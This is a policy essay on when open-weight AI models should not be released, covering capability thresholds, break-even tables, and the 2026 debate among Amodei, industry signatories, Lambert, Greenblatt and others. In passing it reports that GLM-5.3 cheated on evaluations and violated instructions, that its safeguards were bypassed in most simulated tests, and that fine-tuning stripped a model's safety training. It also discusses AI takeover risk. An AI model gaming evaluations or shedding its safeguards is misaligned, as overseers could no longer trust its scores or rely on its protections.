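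A model can be at one level in hacking and another in biology. Its level also depends on the most harmful version that anyone could make from the weights. Tse and colleagues place a model in their green zone, the category for full release, only if its risk stays acceptable even after people remove its refusals or retrain it for harm.

### What each line is meant to stop

Hendrycks and colleagues propose an international agreement, which they compare to the Biological Weapons Convention, against publishing the weights of any model that matches an expert virologist. They consider publication a greater danger than theft by a rival superpower, because terrorists are far more likely than a superpower to make a biological weapon. They therefore want AI companies to protect their weights against terrorists and disloyal employees, but think protection against the most capable states is implausible.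 Under this plan, several governments could have very strong models while the public had none. That might stop one country from dominating the others, but it would do little to stop a small group from seizing power within a country.

Whether a model has crossed this line depends on which test governments use. A treaty based on the written virology test would forbid releasing the weights of the leading closed models, which had passed it by 2025. A treaty based on laboratory trials with novices might allow their release, since models from the same period did not measurably improve novices' performance on the core tasks.

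Greenblatt does not oppose releasing the weights of models that could help amateurs make bioweapons, because he expects open weights to reduce the risk of AI takeover by enough to justify the resulting deaths. But in *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?* he says a company should test properly for this danger, remove virology from the training data and publicly support stricter screening of DNA orders. He would find it unacceptable for a company to release such a model without serious testing and precautions.

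He thinks release probably becomes harmful once models can substantially speed up the development of new biological weapons, against which screening works much less well. He is more confident in a threshold based on faster AI research. He puts it at perhaps 1.5 times faster *algorithmic progress*, meaning improvement in the methods for building AI rather than the use of more chips. At that speed, researchers would make a year's progress in eight months. He guesses that Anthropic's own threshold for AI that speeds up research is somewhat higher. His other test is whether a model can obtain computing power, maintain copies of itself and adapt without human help.

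Abilities that speed up all AI research could reverse the effect of release on the risk of losing control of AI, because a model with them gives much more help to people building stronger AI.

Full automation of research strengthens both the case for release and the case against it. Exclusive control of a system that can do all research would be enormously useful to anyone planning to seize power, so releasing its weights could provide the most protection at this level. But it could also design extremely lethal pathogens for anyone who downloaded it, which is why Greenblatt might still oppose release even if misalignment were solved.

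*Beyond the Binary*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, ties release to demonstrated safety instead of a specific capability. It proposes open release for most models. Frontier models above a safety threshold would go only to approved researchers, much as medical databases such as UK Biobank share records. Other researchers could use a model in a controlled environment without receiving its weights, and a model that nobody could make safe would not be released.

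The proposal leaves the thresholds to government AI safety institutes and other experts, and accepts that the strongest models may stay out of reach for most of the world. That is a large concession if concentrated power is one of the dangers, and the proposal does not weigh the two against each other.

### Company thresholds

AI companies have thresholds too, but crossing them mostly triggers extra safeguards and security, not a ban on publication. Anterola and colleagues compared the thresholds of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and found the closest agreement on weapons made by amateurs. Anthropic's threshold covers significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds, much like OpenAI's "High" level. Google DeepMind's covers help to people with low to medium resources.

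Developers with similarly worded thresholds have made different decisions. Anthropic provisionally treated Claude Opus 4 as over its threshold in May 2025. OpenAI did the same with GPT-5 that year, although it had no definitive evidence. Google DeepMind judged in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its threshold.

Companies agree less about advanced weapons. Anthropic's upper threshold covers models that help expert teams make weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. OpenAI's "Critical" level covers models that help develop a highly dangerous new threat or that complete the whole process of making a biological weapon without people. Google DeepMind has no equivalent. Anthropic concluded in April 2026 that Claude Opus 4.7 had not crossed its upper threshold, but conceded that on a literal reading of the threshold, many models already give such teams "significant help."

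The gap is wider for hacking because Anthropic dropped its unfinished cyber category from its safety policy in February 2026. It restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview even though no written threshold required it to.

For AI research, Anterola and colleagues propose that an assessor measure how fast AI is improving, establish the normal trend, and check whether a new model breaks it. They believe this would cover all three companies' concerns. But a break in the trend shows that research has already sped up, so it could come too late to inform a decision about the model that caused it.

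Developers don't have to follow a competitor's threshold. *Beyond the Binary* points to DeepSeek's R1, an open model whose May 2025 update scored above Claude Opus 4 on a general index while Anthropic was applying extra protections to Opus 4. General scores do not measure danger in biology, so R1 may have been less dangerous than Opus 4, but users could download it either way.

### How much protection release must provide

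The grid shows how much a year of open release must reduce the chance of a lasting concentration of power to offset deaths from misuse. It leaves out ordinary benefits and loss of control. Each entry is the number of deaths divided by the loss from concentration, as in the break-even calculation.

| Misuse deaths added per year | Concentration as bad as 1 billion deaths | As bad as 100 million | As bad as 10 million |
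|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 (Righetti) | 0.0012 points | 0.012 points | 0.12 points |
| 100,000 (Greenblatt) | 0.01 points | 0.1 points | 1 point |
| 3 million (invented) | 0.3 points | 3 points | 30 points |

The top two rows are the earlier estimates for amateur weapons. Righetti's estimate is a median for everything AI adds, so it could be too high or too low for publishing weights alone. The bottom row is for advanced weapons. For example, a rise of one percentage point in the yearly chance of a pandemic that kills 300 million people, ten times as many as COVID-19, would add 3 million expected deaths a year.

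The earlier worked estimate of the protection from open weights was a fall of 0.2 points over the whole period of danger. Spread over ten years, that is 0.02 points a year. Release then breaks even at these levels of misuse:

- 200,000 deaths a year, if concentration is as bad as 1 billion deaths
- 20,000 deaths a year, if it is as bad as 100 million
- 2,000 deaths a year, if it is as bad as 10 million

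On these figures, the highest valuation implies that release turns from beneficial to harmful somewhere between amateur and advanced weapons. With the lowest valuation, release is already harmful for amateur weapons, even on Righetti's estimate.

The 0.02 points is an invented figure, so it helps to test the grid against a wider range. The earlier table of possible protection combined three values for the chance of concentration (1%, 10% and 25%) with three for the share of that chance that open weights remove (1/500, 1/50 and 1/10). Spread over ten years, eight of the nine combinations reach 0.0012 points a year. Five reach 0.01, one of them only just. Only the most favorable combination reaches 0.12, and none reaches 0.3.

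These counts separate the cells fairly well, though they are not probabilities. A cut of 0.0012 points is easy to defend, while 0.01 is plausible but depends on a share that nobody appears to have estimated. A cut of 0.12 requires both a high risk of concentration and unusually effective open weights. A cut of 1 point a year would remove a 10% risk within a decade, and a cut of 30 points is larger than the total risk at any of the three values.

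Stronger models might also protect people better, which would make the bottom row easier to reach. But to offset 3 million deaths at the highest valuation, a year of release would have to provide 15 times as much protection as the worked estimate, and there is no evidence for an increase anywhere near that large. Stronger models would be more useful to opposition parties and courts, but these groups would still have far fewer chips than a government or a large AI company.

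Counting the risk of loss of control can strengthen or weaken the case for release. If the chance of takeover is 30% and a takeover would kill half of humanity, release could instead offset the deaths in the three rows by lowering that chance by about 0.0003, 0.0024 or 0.07 percentage points a year.

If release at the faster-research level instead raised the chance of takeover by 0.1 points a year, it would add 4.1 million expected deaths, more than the bottom row. Even at the highest valuation, the chance of concentration would have to fall by 0.41 points a year to offset this, and none of the nine combinations produces a fall that large. Nobody appears to have measured the effect of release on takeover at this level, so the 0.1 is an illustration. Someone who thinks takeover is nearly impossible would reject it and would need another reason to set the threshold at this level.

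### Where the strongest open models stand

In biology, the strongest open models are probably at or near the level where they could help amateurs make weapons, by the companies' cautious standard. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, an open model, was similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025. OpenAI was already treating the earlier GPT-5 as High in biology. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 are newer than GLM-5.2.

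This is an inference from general ability, and a model can be good at programming but poor at virology. The companies' standard is also precautionary. The laboratory trial with novices used a stricter standard, but it tested models from 2025.

It is harder to say whether any open model has reached the capability level for advanced biological weapons. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.7 had not crossed its upper threshold, but this offers limited reassurance because the best open models may now be more capable than April's closed models.

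GLM-5.3 is close to the advanced level in hacking. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested it for Anthropic and concluded that, like Claude Mythos Preview, it is highly capable of building complete attacks autonomously. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, but never worked on Anthropic's protected models.

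*Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a working attack in 50 of 410 attempts on a benchmark of flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. On another benchmark, it took full control of the target program in 4% of 100 randomly chosen tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 failed every time. A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, used eight hours of computing, 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40 to combine two known flaws into an attack.

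Anthropic sells closed models, so these results need independent support. CAISI provides some, since Fasano and colleagues report that it also found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Z.ai's decision to delay releasing the weights is also consistent with them.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. AISI had warned that it could not predict from its measurements whether open models would repeat Mythos Preview's jump. GLM-5.3 has nearly repeated it on the Chrome benchmark.

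GLM-5.3 still seems to fall short of OpenAI's Critical level for hacking, at which a model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Anthropic's researchers worked alongside GLM-5.3 when it found unknown flaws, and the cheap attack by the Flash version relied on published ones. Breaking into a whole network also takes more than one successful attack. But *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular's October tests recorded successes in multi-stage attacks. The model also violated instructions in separate evaluations, which is a reason to check how it got its scores.

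There is much less evidence about AI research. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that GLM-5.3 ranked second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on FrontierSWE, a test of difficult software projects. Research involves a lot of programming, so this is a warning sign. But the ranking does not show how much the model would speed up a research team, which Greenblatt's line depends on, or whether the model could keep copies of itself running.

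### Is a fixed line too crude?

How much harm a model can do depends on what else people can download and how well defenders have prepared, and a threshold based only on capability leaves out both. Tse and colleagues therefore assess four things together: how people will deploy the model, who could misuse it, what it can do, and how well society can withstand the harm. Under their approach, a model could be too dangerous to release one year and acceptable a few years later.

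A capability threshold is less useful for deciding whether to release a model once people can download comparable ones. OpenAI defines its High level in biology by comparison with the tools available in 2021, so a model can be rated High even if people can already download one just as helpful. Once several open models have reached a level, withholding another might prevent few deaths, and releasing it might add little protection against concentrated power, so the decision could depend on the ordinary benefits of release.

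The argument that a release adds little risk when similar open models exist does not apply to the first open model to reach a capability level. After that, developers can use the same argument to excuse every later release, so a threshold matters most before any open model has crossed it. In biology, this is a reason to focus on advanced weapons, since open models have probably already reached the threshold for helping amateurs.

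Better defences also change the lower line more than the higher one. If DNA screening prevented three-quarters of the 100,000 deaths a year that Greenblatt estimates, the required cut in the chance of concentration would fall from 0.01 to 0.0025 points at the highest valuation. Screening would do much less against new pathogens, so the bottom row of the grid would barely change.

Anterola and colleagues estimate that public hosted access would add $67.9 billion a year in harm from hacking. Nearly three-quarters of that comes from common crimes such as phishing, which defenders are best placed to stop. Preventing three-quarters of the harm from these crimes would reduce the total to $30.7 billion, and preventing all of it would leave about $18 billion. Both totals are far above their $1 billion limit, so better defences against common crime would not be enough to justify releasing a model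 as capable as Mythos Preview.

A changing threshold also has drawbacks. If each company adjusts its threshold to what rivals have published, one company's lax decision gives the others a reason to relax theirs. Outsiders also find it hard to check a judgment that combines four uncertain factors. The test that Anterola and colleagues propose, based on AISI's simulated network attack, is easier to verify than a claim about how well society would cope.

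The result of even this test depends on the computing budget, because models complete more of the attack when they can use more computing. AISI's results show no sign of this levelling off. A model that fails ten times out of ten on the standard budget might succeed on a larger one. As computing gets cheaper, attackers could use old weights to do what the developer's tests had ruled out. A developer of open weights should therefore test with a larger budget than attackers can afford today.

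Released weights cannot be recalled, so a developer that sets the capability limit for release too high can correct the mistake only for future models. It is safer to start with a strict limit, which can be raised later, and to name in advance the evidence that would justify raising it.

For models that help amateurs build weapons, that evidence could be a law extending DNA screening to private buyers and proof that suppliers follow it. Greenblatt would accept a company weakening its commitments at this level if it made a clear public case that admitted the downsides. For models that speed up AI research, the developer would instead need evidence that people can control the systems this research produces.

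## Whether supporters and critics disagree about facts or about values

Any limit on open release depends on judgments about how likely a release is to cause or prevent a catastrophe and how bad each catastrophe would be. People who argue about open weights rarely say which of the two they disagree about. In the main public exchange of 2026, the two sides agreed on more than many of their supporters assumed.

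### The July letter and Amodei's reply

In July 2026 Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a fraction of the price. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the Trump administration had weighed action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese companies accused of distilling American ones. On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared an open letter urging Washington not to restrict open weights. Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and well over a hundred other organisations signed it, but Anthropic did not.

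Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) concedes that open weights "carry real and distinct risks" but calls prohibition the wrong response. Its signatories argue that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. They add that closed models can also be breached or misused, or fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms."

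Amodei replied three days later in a statement for Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated banning open weights, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good." He agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, strengthen competition for at least some uses and give customers more control, and that targeted laws should deal with distillation. He argued that banning American companies from using Chinese models would not stop attackers, because few attackers are legitimate American businesses.

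He rejected two claims that he attributed to the letter: that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. The signatories had made weaker claims. They wrote that defenders need comparable models, which can be true even if attackers gain more, and that safety "may" depend on letting more people test models. Some of Anthropic's critics had likewise accused the company of wanting a ban it had not asked for.

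The two sides therefore differ mainly about highly capable models. Amodei wants mandatory tests before any of these models are released, open or closed, while the signatories want to wait for demonstrated harm. It is unclear whether they would count a bad test result as demonstrated harm. Amodei doesn't explain what should happen to an open model that fails, and blocking its release would amount to banning it. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander called Anthropic's position ambiguous for a related reason. He says the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, so support for harmless open models could soon exclude the strongest ones.

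The White House plan that exempts American open models from testing came eleven days after the letter. Closed developers submit their models voluntarily, but according to Xinhua, some people in the industry consider it risky to release a model without the review.

### Supporters who accept limits

Support for open weights is conditional more often than the slogans suggest. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, a 2025 guest article in AI Frontiers, argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default. They should restrict a model only if it poses an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce, and only on evidence that meets a minimum level of confidence. The author fears a "digital feudalism" in which small businesses and public agencies depend on a handful of companies for tools they cannot inspect or change. But the author would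 accept a rule, close to what Amodei asks for, that developers obtain outside evaluations before release, share the findings with a government institute and document their decision.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues from the position of countries that cannot train their own models. Only 30 countries host public cloud regions with the chips AI needs, so for most others a downloaded model is one of the few ways to avoid depending on foreign providers. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restrictions push people towards channels that nobody monitors. The evidence includes a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using banned AI tools.

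These examples show that people evade restrictions on things they want, but not that terrorists would find an equivalent of an unpublished model, since there would be no copy to smuggle unless someone stole it. Gomes accepts that limits on access can reduce real risks from extreme capabilities, and proposes building controls into chips. One rule would tie models at roughly the current frontier to approved installations and prevent unauthorised copying. For the models that matter most in this dispute, that would be closer to controlled access than to open weights.

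Nathan Lambert, whose newsletter Interconnects signed the July letter, opposed any general ban in his April article *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*. He expected that if the United States stopped building the best open models, another country would take over. He also acknowledged that hacking might be a "red line" beyond which publishing weights becomes "morally grey." He was reassured that open developers took 6 to 18 months to reproduce a closed capability, a lag he called a "total blessing," and that running a model as large as Claude Mythos Preview would cost perhaps $10,000 a day.

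Both reassurances have since weakened. About four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3 nearly matched it on a benchmark of Chrome flaws, and a smaller version of GLM-5.3 turned two known flaws into an attack for about $20. This is only one benchmark, but it partly answers Lambert's question from April about whether open models were keeping pace on hacking in particular. If they were, and defenders had gained little from Mythos Preview, he wanted people to study how to monitor and perhaps regulate that specific skill.

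On the other side, Ryan Greenblatt and Alexander both worry about AI takeover, but neither campaigns against open weights. Alexander says that most AI safety organisations have stayed "quietly neutral" and that he knows of none that makes the issue central to its activism.

### Swapping the probabilities

One way to tell whether two people disagree about facts or values is to keep one person's values fixed and replace their probabilities with the other's. If that person's verdict changes, the two disagreed about facts. If it stays the same, better evidence on those probabilities will not end the argument.

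Suppose a supporter thinks open release adds 12,000 misuse deaths a year, which is Righetti's estimate for biological attacks by individuals, and reduces the chance of a lasting concentration of power by 0.02 percentage points a year. A critic thinks it adds 100,000 deaths, which is Greenblatt's estimate, and reduces that chance by only 0.002 points. The figures for concentration of power are illustrative. The table leaves out everyday benefits and loss of control.

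| Loss from lasting concentration, in equivalent deaths | Verdict with the supporter's probabilities | Verdict with the critic's probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | Withhold (2,000 averted, 12,000 added) | Withhold (200 averted, 100,000 added) |
| 100 million | Release (20,000 averted) | Withhold (2,000 averted) |
| 1 billion | Release (200,000 averted) | Withhold (20,000 averted) |
| 8 billion | Release (1.6 million averted) | Release (160,000 averted) |

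Someone who considers the loss as bad as between 60 million and 5 billion deaths would publish the weights on the supporter's estimates but withhold them on the critic's. Someone who values it below that range would withhold them on either set of estimates, and someone who values it above the range would publish on either. Each limit is the number of deaths that publishing adds divided by the amount it reduces the probability of the loss, so the lower limit is 12,000 / 0.0002 = 60 million. The range is wide because the two people's estimates are far apart. As their estimates converge, the range shrinks, and differences in values explain more of any remaining disagreement.

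Supporters and critics rarely give a full set of numbers, but their writing shows which inputs they rely on. The last column below is inferred from what each has written.

| Who | Inputs the position depends on | Would the other side's probabilities change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the letter | Defenders need comparable models; a few closed models concentrate risk | Perhaps for biology, which the letter does not mention |
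| Amodei | Attackers may gain more than defenders; published safeguards are weak | Yes on releasing a model, probably not on testing it first |
| AI Frontiers' guest author | Evidence of catastrophe is too uncertain; dependence on a few companies is harmful | Not unless the estimates also became more certain |
| Gomes | Restriction moves use out of sight; poorer countries lack alternatives | Yes for extreme capabilities |
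| Lambert | Open models lag; few people can run the largest; other countries would fill the gap | Yes for a specific skill, but not in favour of a general ban |
| Greenblatt | A 30% chance of takeover, which outside research can lower | Yes, towards opposing release |
| Alexander | A small disaster will come before a large one; open models lag by six months | Yes, if contagious viruses would give no warning |

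Most of these people would probably change at least part of their verdict if they changed their minds about the facts, so the dispute is more factual than it sounds. Unexpectedly, Greenblatt would turn against open weights if he were convinced that AI is less dangerous.

The guest author in AI Frontiers is the hardest to persuade, because they treat confidence as a third factor in risk, alongside probability and consequence. That is reasonable as a warning against trusting precise figures, but an expected death toll that already averages over the uncertainty should not be discounted again for being uncertain. The author also does not apply this discount to the forecast of digital feudalism, which is uncertain too.

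### Factual cruxes

Supporters and critics disagree about whether access helps defenders more than attackers. Both could be right, because the signatories argue from cybersecurity and Amodei's example is biology. Defenders can usually fix software much faster than they can produce a vaccine. People who agree on this could support publishing a strong hacking model and oppose publishing a strong virology model.

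*Do substitutes exist?* Lambert believes that a country can influence open models but that nobody can fully stop them. Gomes compares weights to encryption software, which the United States failed to contain in the 1990s. The comparison fits models that people have already downloaded, but it fits less well for the first model with some new ability, because its developer can still keep the weights on its own servers.

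Hosted models may also be substitutes if their safeguards fail. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to undo GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training with as few as ten examples and for less than $0.20. The model is old, and OpenAI can change or close the service, but the result supports the signatories' complaint that people wrongly assume closed systems are safe.

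*Does release spread power?* The signatories think that open weights keep the gains of AI "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands." They mostly mean market power. Competition between cloud companies may lower prices without making a coup any harder. The argument about dictatorship depends on what people with few chips can do with the weights. The letter doesn't address this, except by asking the government to give startups and researchers more computing power.

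### Why the estimates stay far apart

If the dispute is largely factual, discussion might narrow it, though a study of a related dispute gives little reason for optimism. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an eight-week project in spring 2023, in which researchers asked 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 who were not to work out together why they disagreed. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant 31.

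The median worried participant initially put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and ended at 20%. The median sceptic went from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main cause of the disagreement. Participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups on average.

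Much of the disagreement came from general assumptions about how the world works. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has. The worried group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of others. That group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations. This part of the disagreement is about evidence, not values, but new evidence resolves it slowly.

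Doubts about long arguments apply to both sides of the open-weights debate. Greenblatt's case for tolerating release has several steps, and so does the case that published weights would prevent a dictatorship. Someone who distrusts long arguments about AI takeover should also hesitate over long arguments about AI-enabled coups. Anyone who accepts only one of these arguments needs to explain why.

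One sceptic in the study wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policy response as a 25% chance. That holds for precautions whose burden is small compared with either risk. But open release would cause deaths, so the difference between the estimates matters. If release removed the same small share of the risk in both cases, that could justify the deaths on the 25% estimate but not on the 1% estimate.

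The study is limited as evidence about open weights because it asked about AI catastrophe in general and the researchers chose participants for their strong disagreement. Evidence may change estimates of misuse more readily, as it did when some forecasters lowered theirs after the laboratory trial with novices. The two groups were also much closer when asked about a broader set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, with a median estimate of 30% among the sceptics and 40% among the worried group.

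### Value cruxes

Some people who fear concentrated power worry about dependence on a few companies, while others worry about a permanent dictatorship. Alexander raises the first worry by asking whether people will enter an age of advanced AI as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs." Such dependence is much more likely than dictatorship but much less terrible. Supporters of releasing weights greatly overstate their case if they combine the probability of dependence with the severity of dictatorship.

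Some supporters would reject the calculation altogether. Lambert lists four motives for wanting open models: commercial gain, scientific progress, fear of concentrated power, and freedom, which he sums up by asking why anyone should get to control the world's most powerful technologies. Someone motivated by freedom may regard running a model on their own computer as a right that a government must not trade for a small reduction in risk. They would still support release under any estimate of the risk short of near-certain disaster. Lambert says his own motive is scientific progress, where evidence matters more.

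The guest author compares AI with groceries, electricity and the web, which society would not restrict without specific evidence of harm. But a government can restrict electricity later if it proves dangerous, and it cannot recall released weights. If a test can reveal something useful and the delay does little harm, there is therefore a case for putting some of the burden of proof on developers, and it doesn't require any special hostility to technology. On this point the two sides may disagree less than they appear to, since the guest author and Amodei both accept evaluation before release. They would disagree about how bad a result must be to stop a release.

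**Who may impose an irreversible risk**

Greenblatt thinks that publishing a model able to help amateurs make biological weapons probably does more good than harm, but he objects to a company deciding this alone. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* he makes an exception for a decision by an impartial and legitimate third party, such as a representative and reasonably informed citizens' assembly. Someone can therefore agree with all his probability estimates and with how he values the outcomes, and still oppose a particular release because of who chose it.

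Lambert has a similar complaint about closed developers. When Anthropic gave only a few partners access to Mythos Preview, he objected that leaving one private company to determine the security of essential infrastructure was "not a tenable equilibrium." Both men dislike a company making such a choice for everyone else, but Anthropic could widen access the following month, whereas a developer cannot take back weights it has published.

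Mandatory testing appeals to people who trust a government to run the tests fairly. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reports that Anthropic has proposed a regulator, modelled on the US aviation authority, to screen advanced models before release. It also reports that the White House, after a dispute with Anthropic over a security flaw, imposed export controls that took the company's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks. Supporters of open weights can cite this as an example of how officials might use the power to block a model. Supporters of testing can reply that fixed rules and published results would leave officials less discretion than they have now.

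Gomes proposes controls on chips but shares the fear of abuse, since a government could use the controls to shut down computing it finds inconvenient. The suggested safeguards include requiring several parties to approve any restriction, keeping logs that outsiders can audit, and letting rules expire unless governments renew them. Amodei says that testing would have to be global to work and would need the Chinese government's participation. People who think this is unrealistic may reject his plan even if they agree with him about the danger.

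### Commercial interests

Nearly every company in this dispute would profit from the policy it recommends. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, doubts that any side's stated principles fully explain its position. The table lists the main interests.

| Party | Position | How it could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Led the letter | More organisations running their own models means more buyers of its chips |
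| Replit and other companies that build on models | Signed | Cheaper models, more control and pressure on closed developers' prices |
| OpenAI and Google | Signed | Less government say over which models companies may sell, though both earn money from closed models |
| Anthropic | Did not sign; wants tests for all highly capable models | Open models undercut its closed ones, and tests could slow them down |
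| Moonshot AI | Publishes its weights | Adoption and attention, which help it sell access and subscriptions |

Nvidia's further reason, according to Lambert (2026) in *Open-source AI without Jensen*, is to avoid depending on a few large customers that could develop their own chips. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, Lambert writes that Chinese developers originally turned to open release to win adoption, attention and feedback, especially in the San Francisco Bay Area. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution notes in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot can keep selling its own service after other companies begin hosting Kimi K3. Buyers also have a stake. Airbnb, for example, runs its customer service agent on Alibaba's Qwen, according to the Reuters story carried by NDTV.

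Self-interest explains Nvidia's and Replit's positions very well, but it explains others less well. If it were the only motive, OpenAI and Google would not have signed, because they depend on the same closed business model as Anthropic. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public after investors valued it at $965 billion in May. Amodei still opposed a ban on Chinese models, which would have removed some of the company's cheapest competitors. But mandatory tests would burden open developers more than closed ones if passing them required safeguards that work only on a hosted service.

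Employees do not always share their employer's position. A few days after the letter, Anthropic joined more than 1,100 people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other developers in a petition asking the US government to help develop ways to "deliberately pace" frontier AI. Three of the companies whose employees signed had just warned the government against premature restrictions on open models. The two requests are compatible, since a government could slow the most advanced training without restricting the models people can already download.

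The individuals in this debate also have interests. Lambert has built a career on open models, which he says offered him a distinctive path when he was not an AI insider. Greenblatt and Alexander have no product at stake, but both want to preserve political influence for the fight against AI takeover. Their restraint in opposing releases is partly tactical, so it understates how dangerous they think some releases would be.
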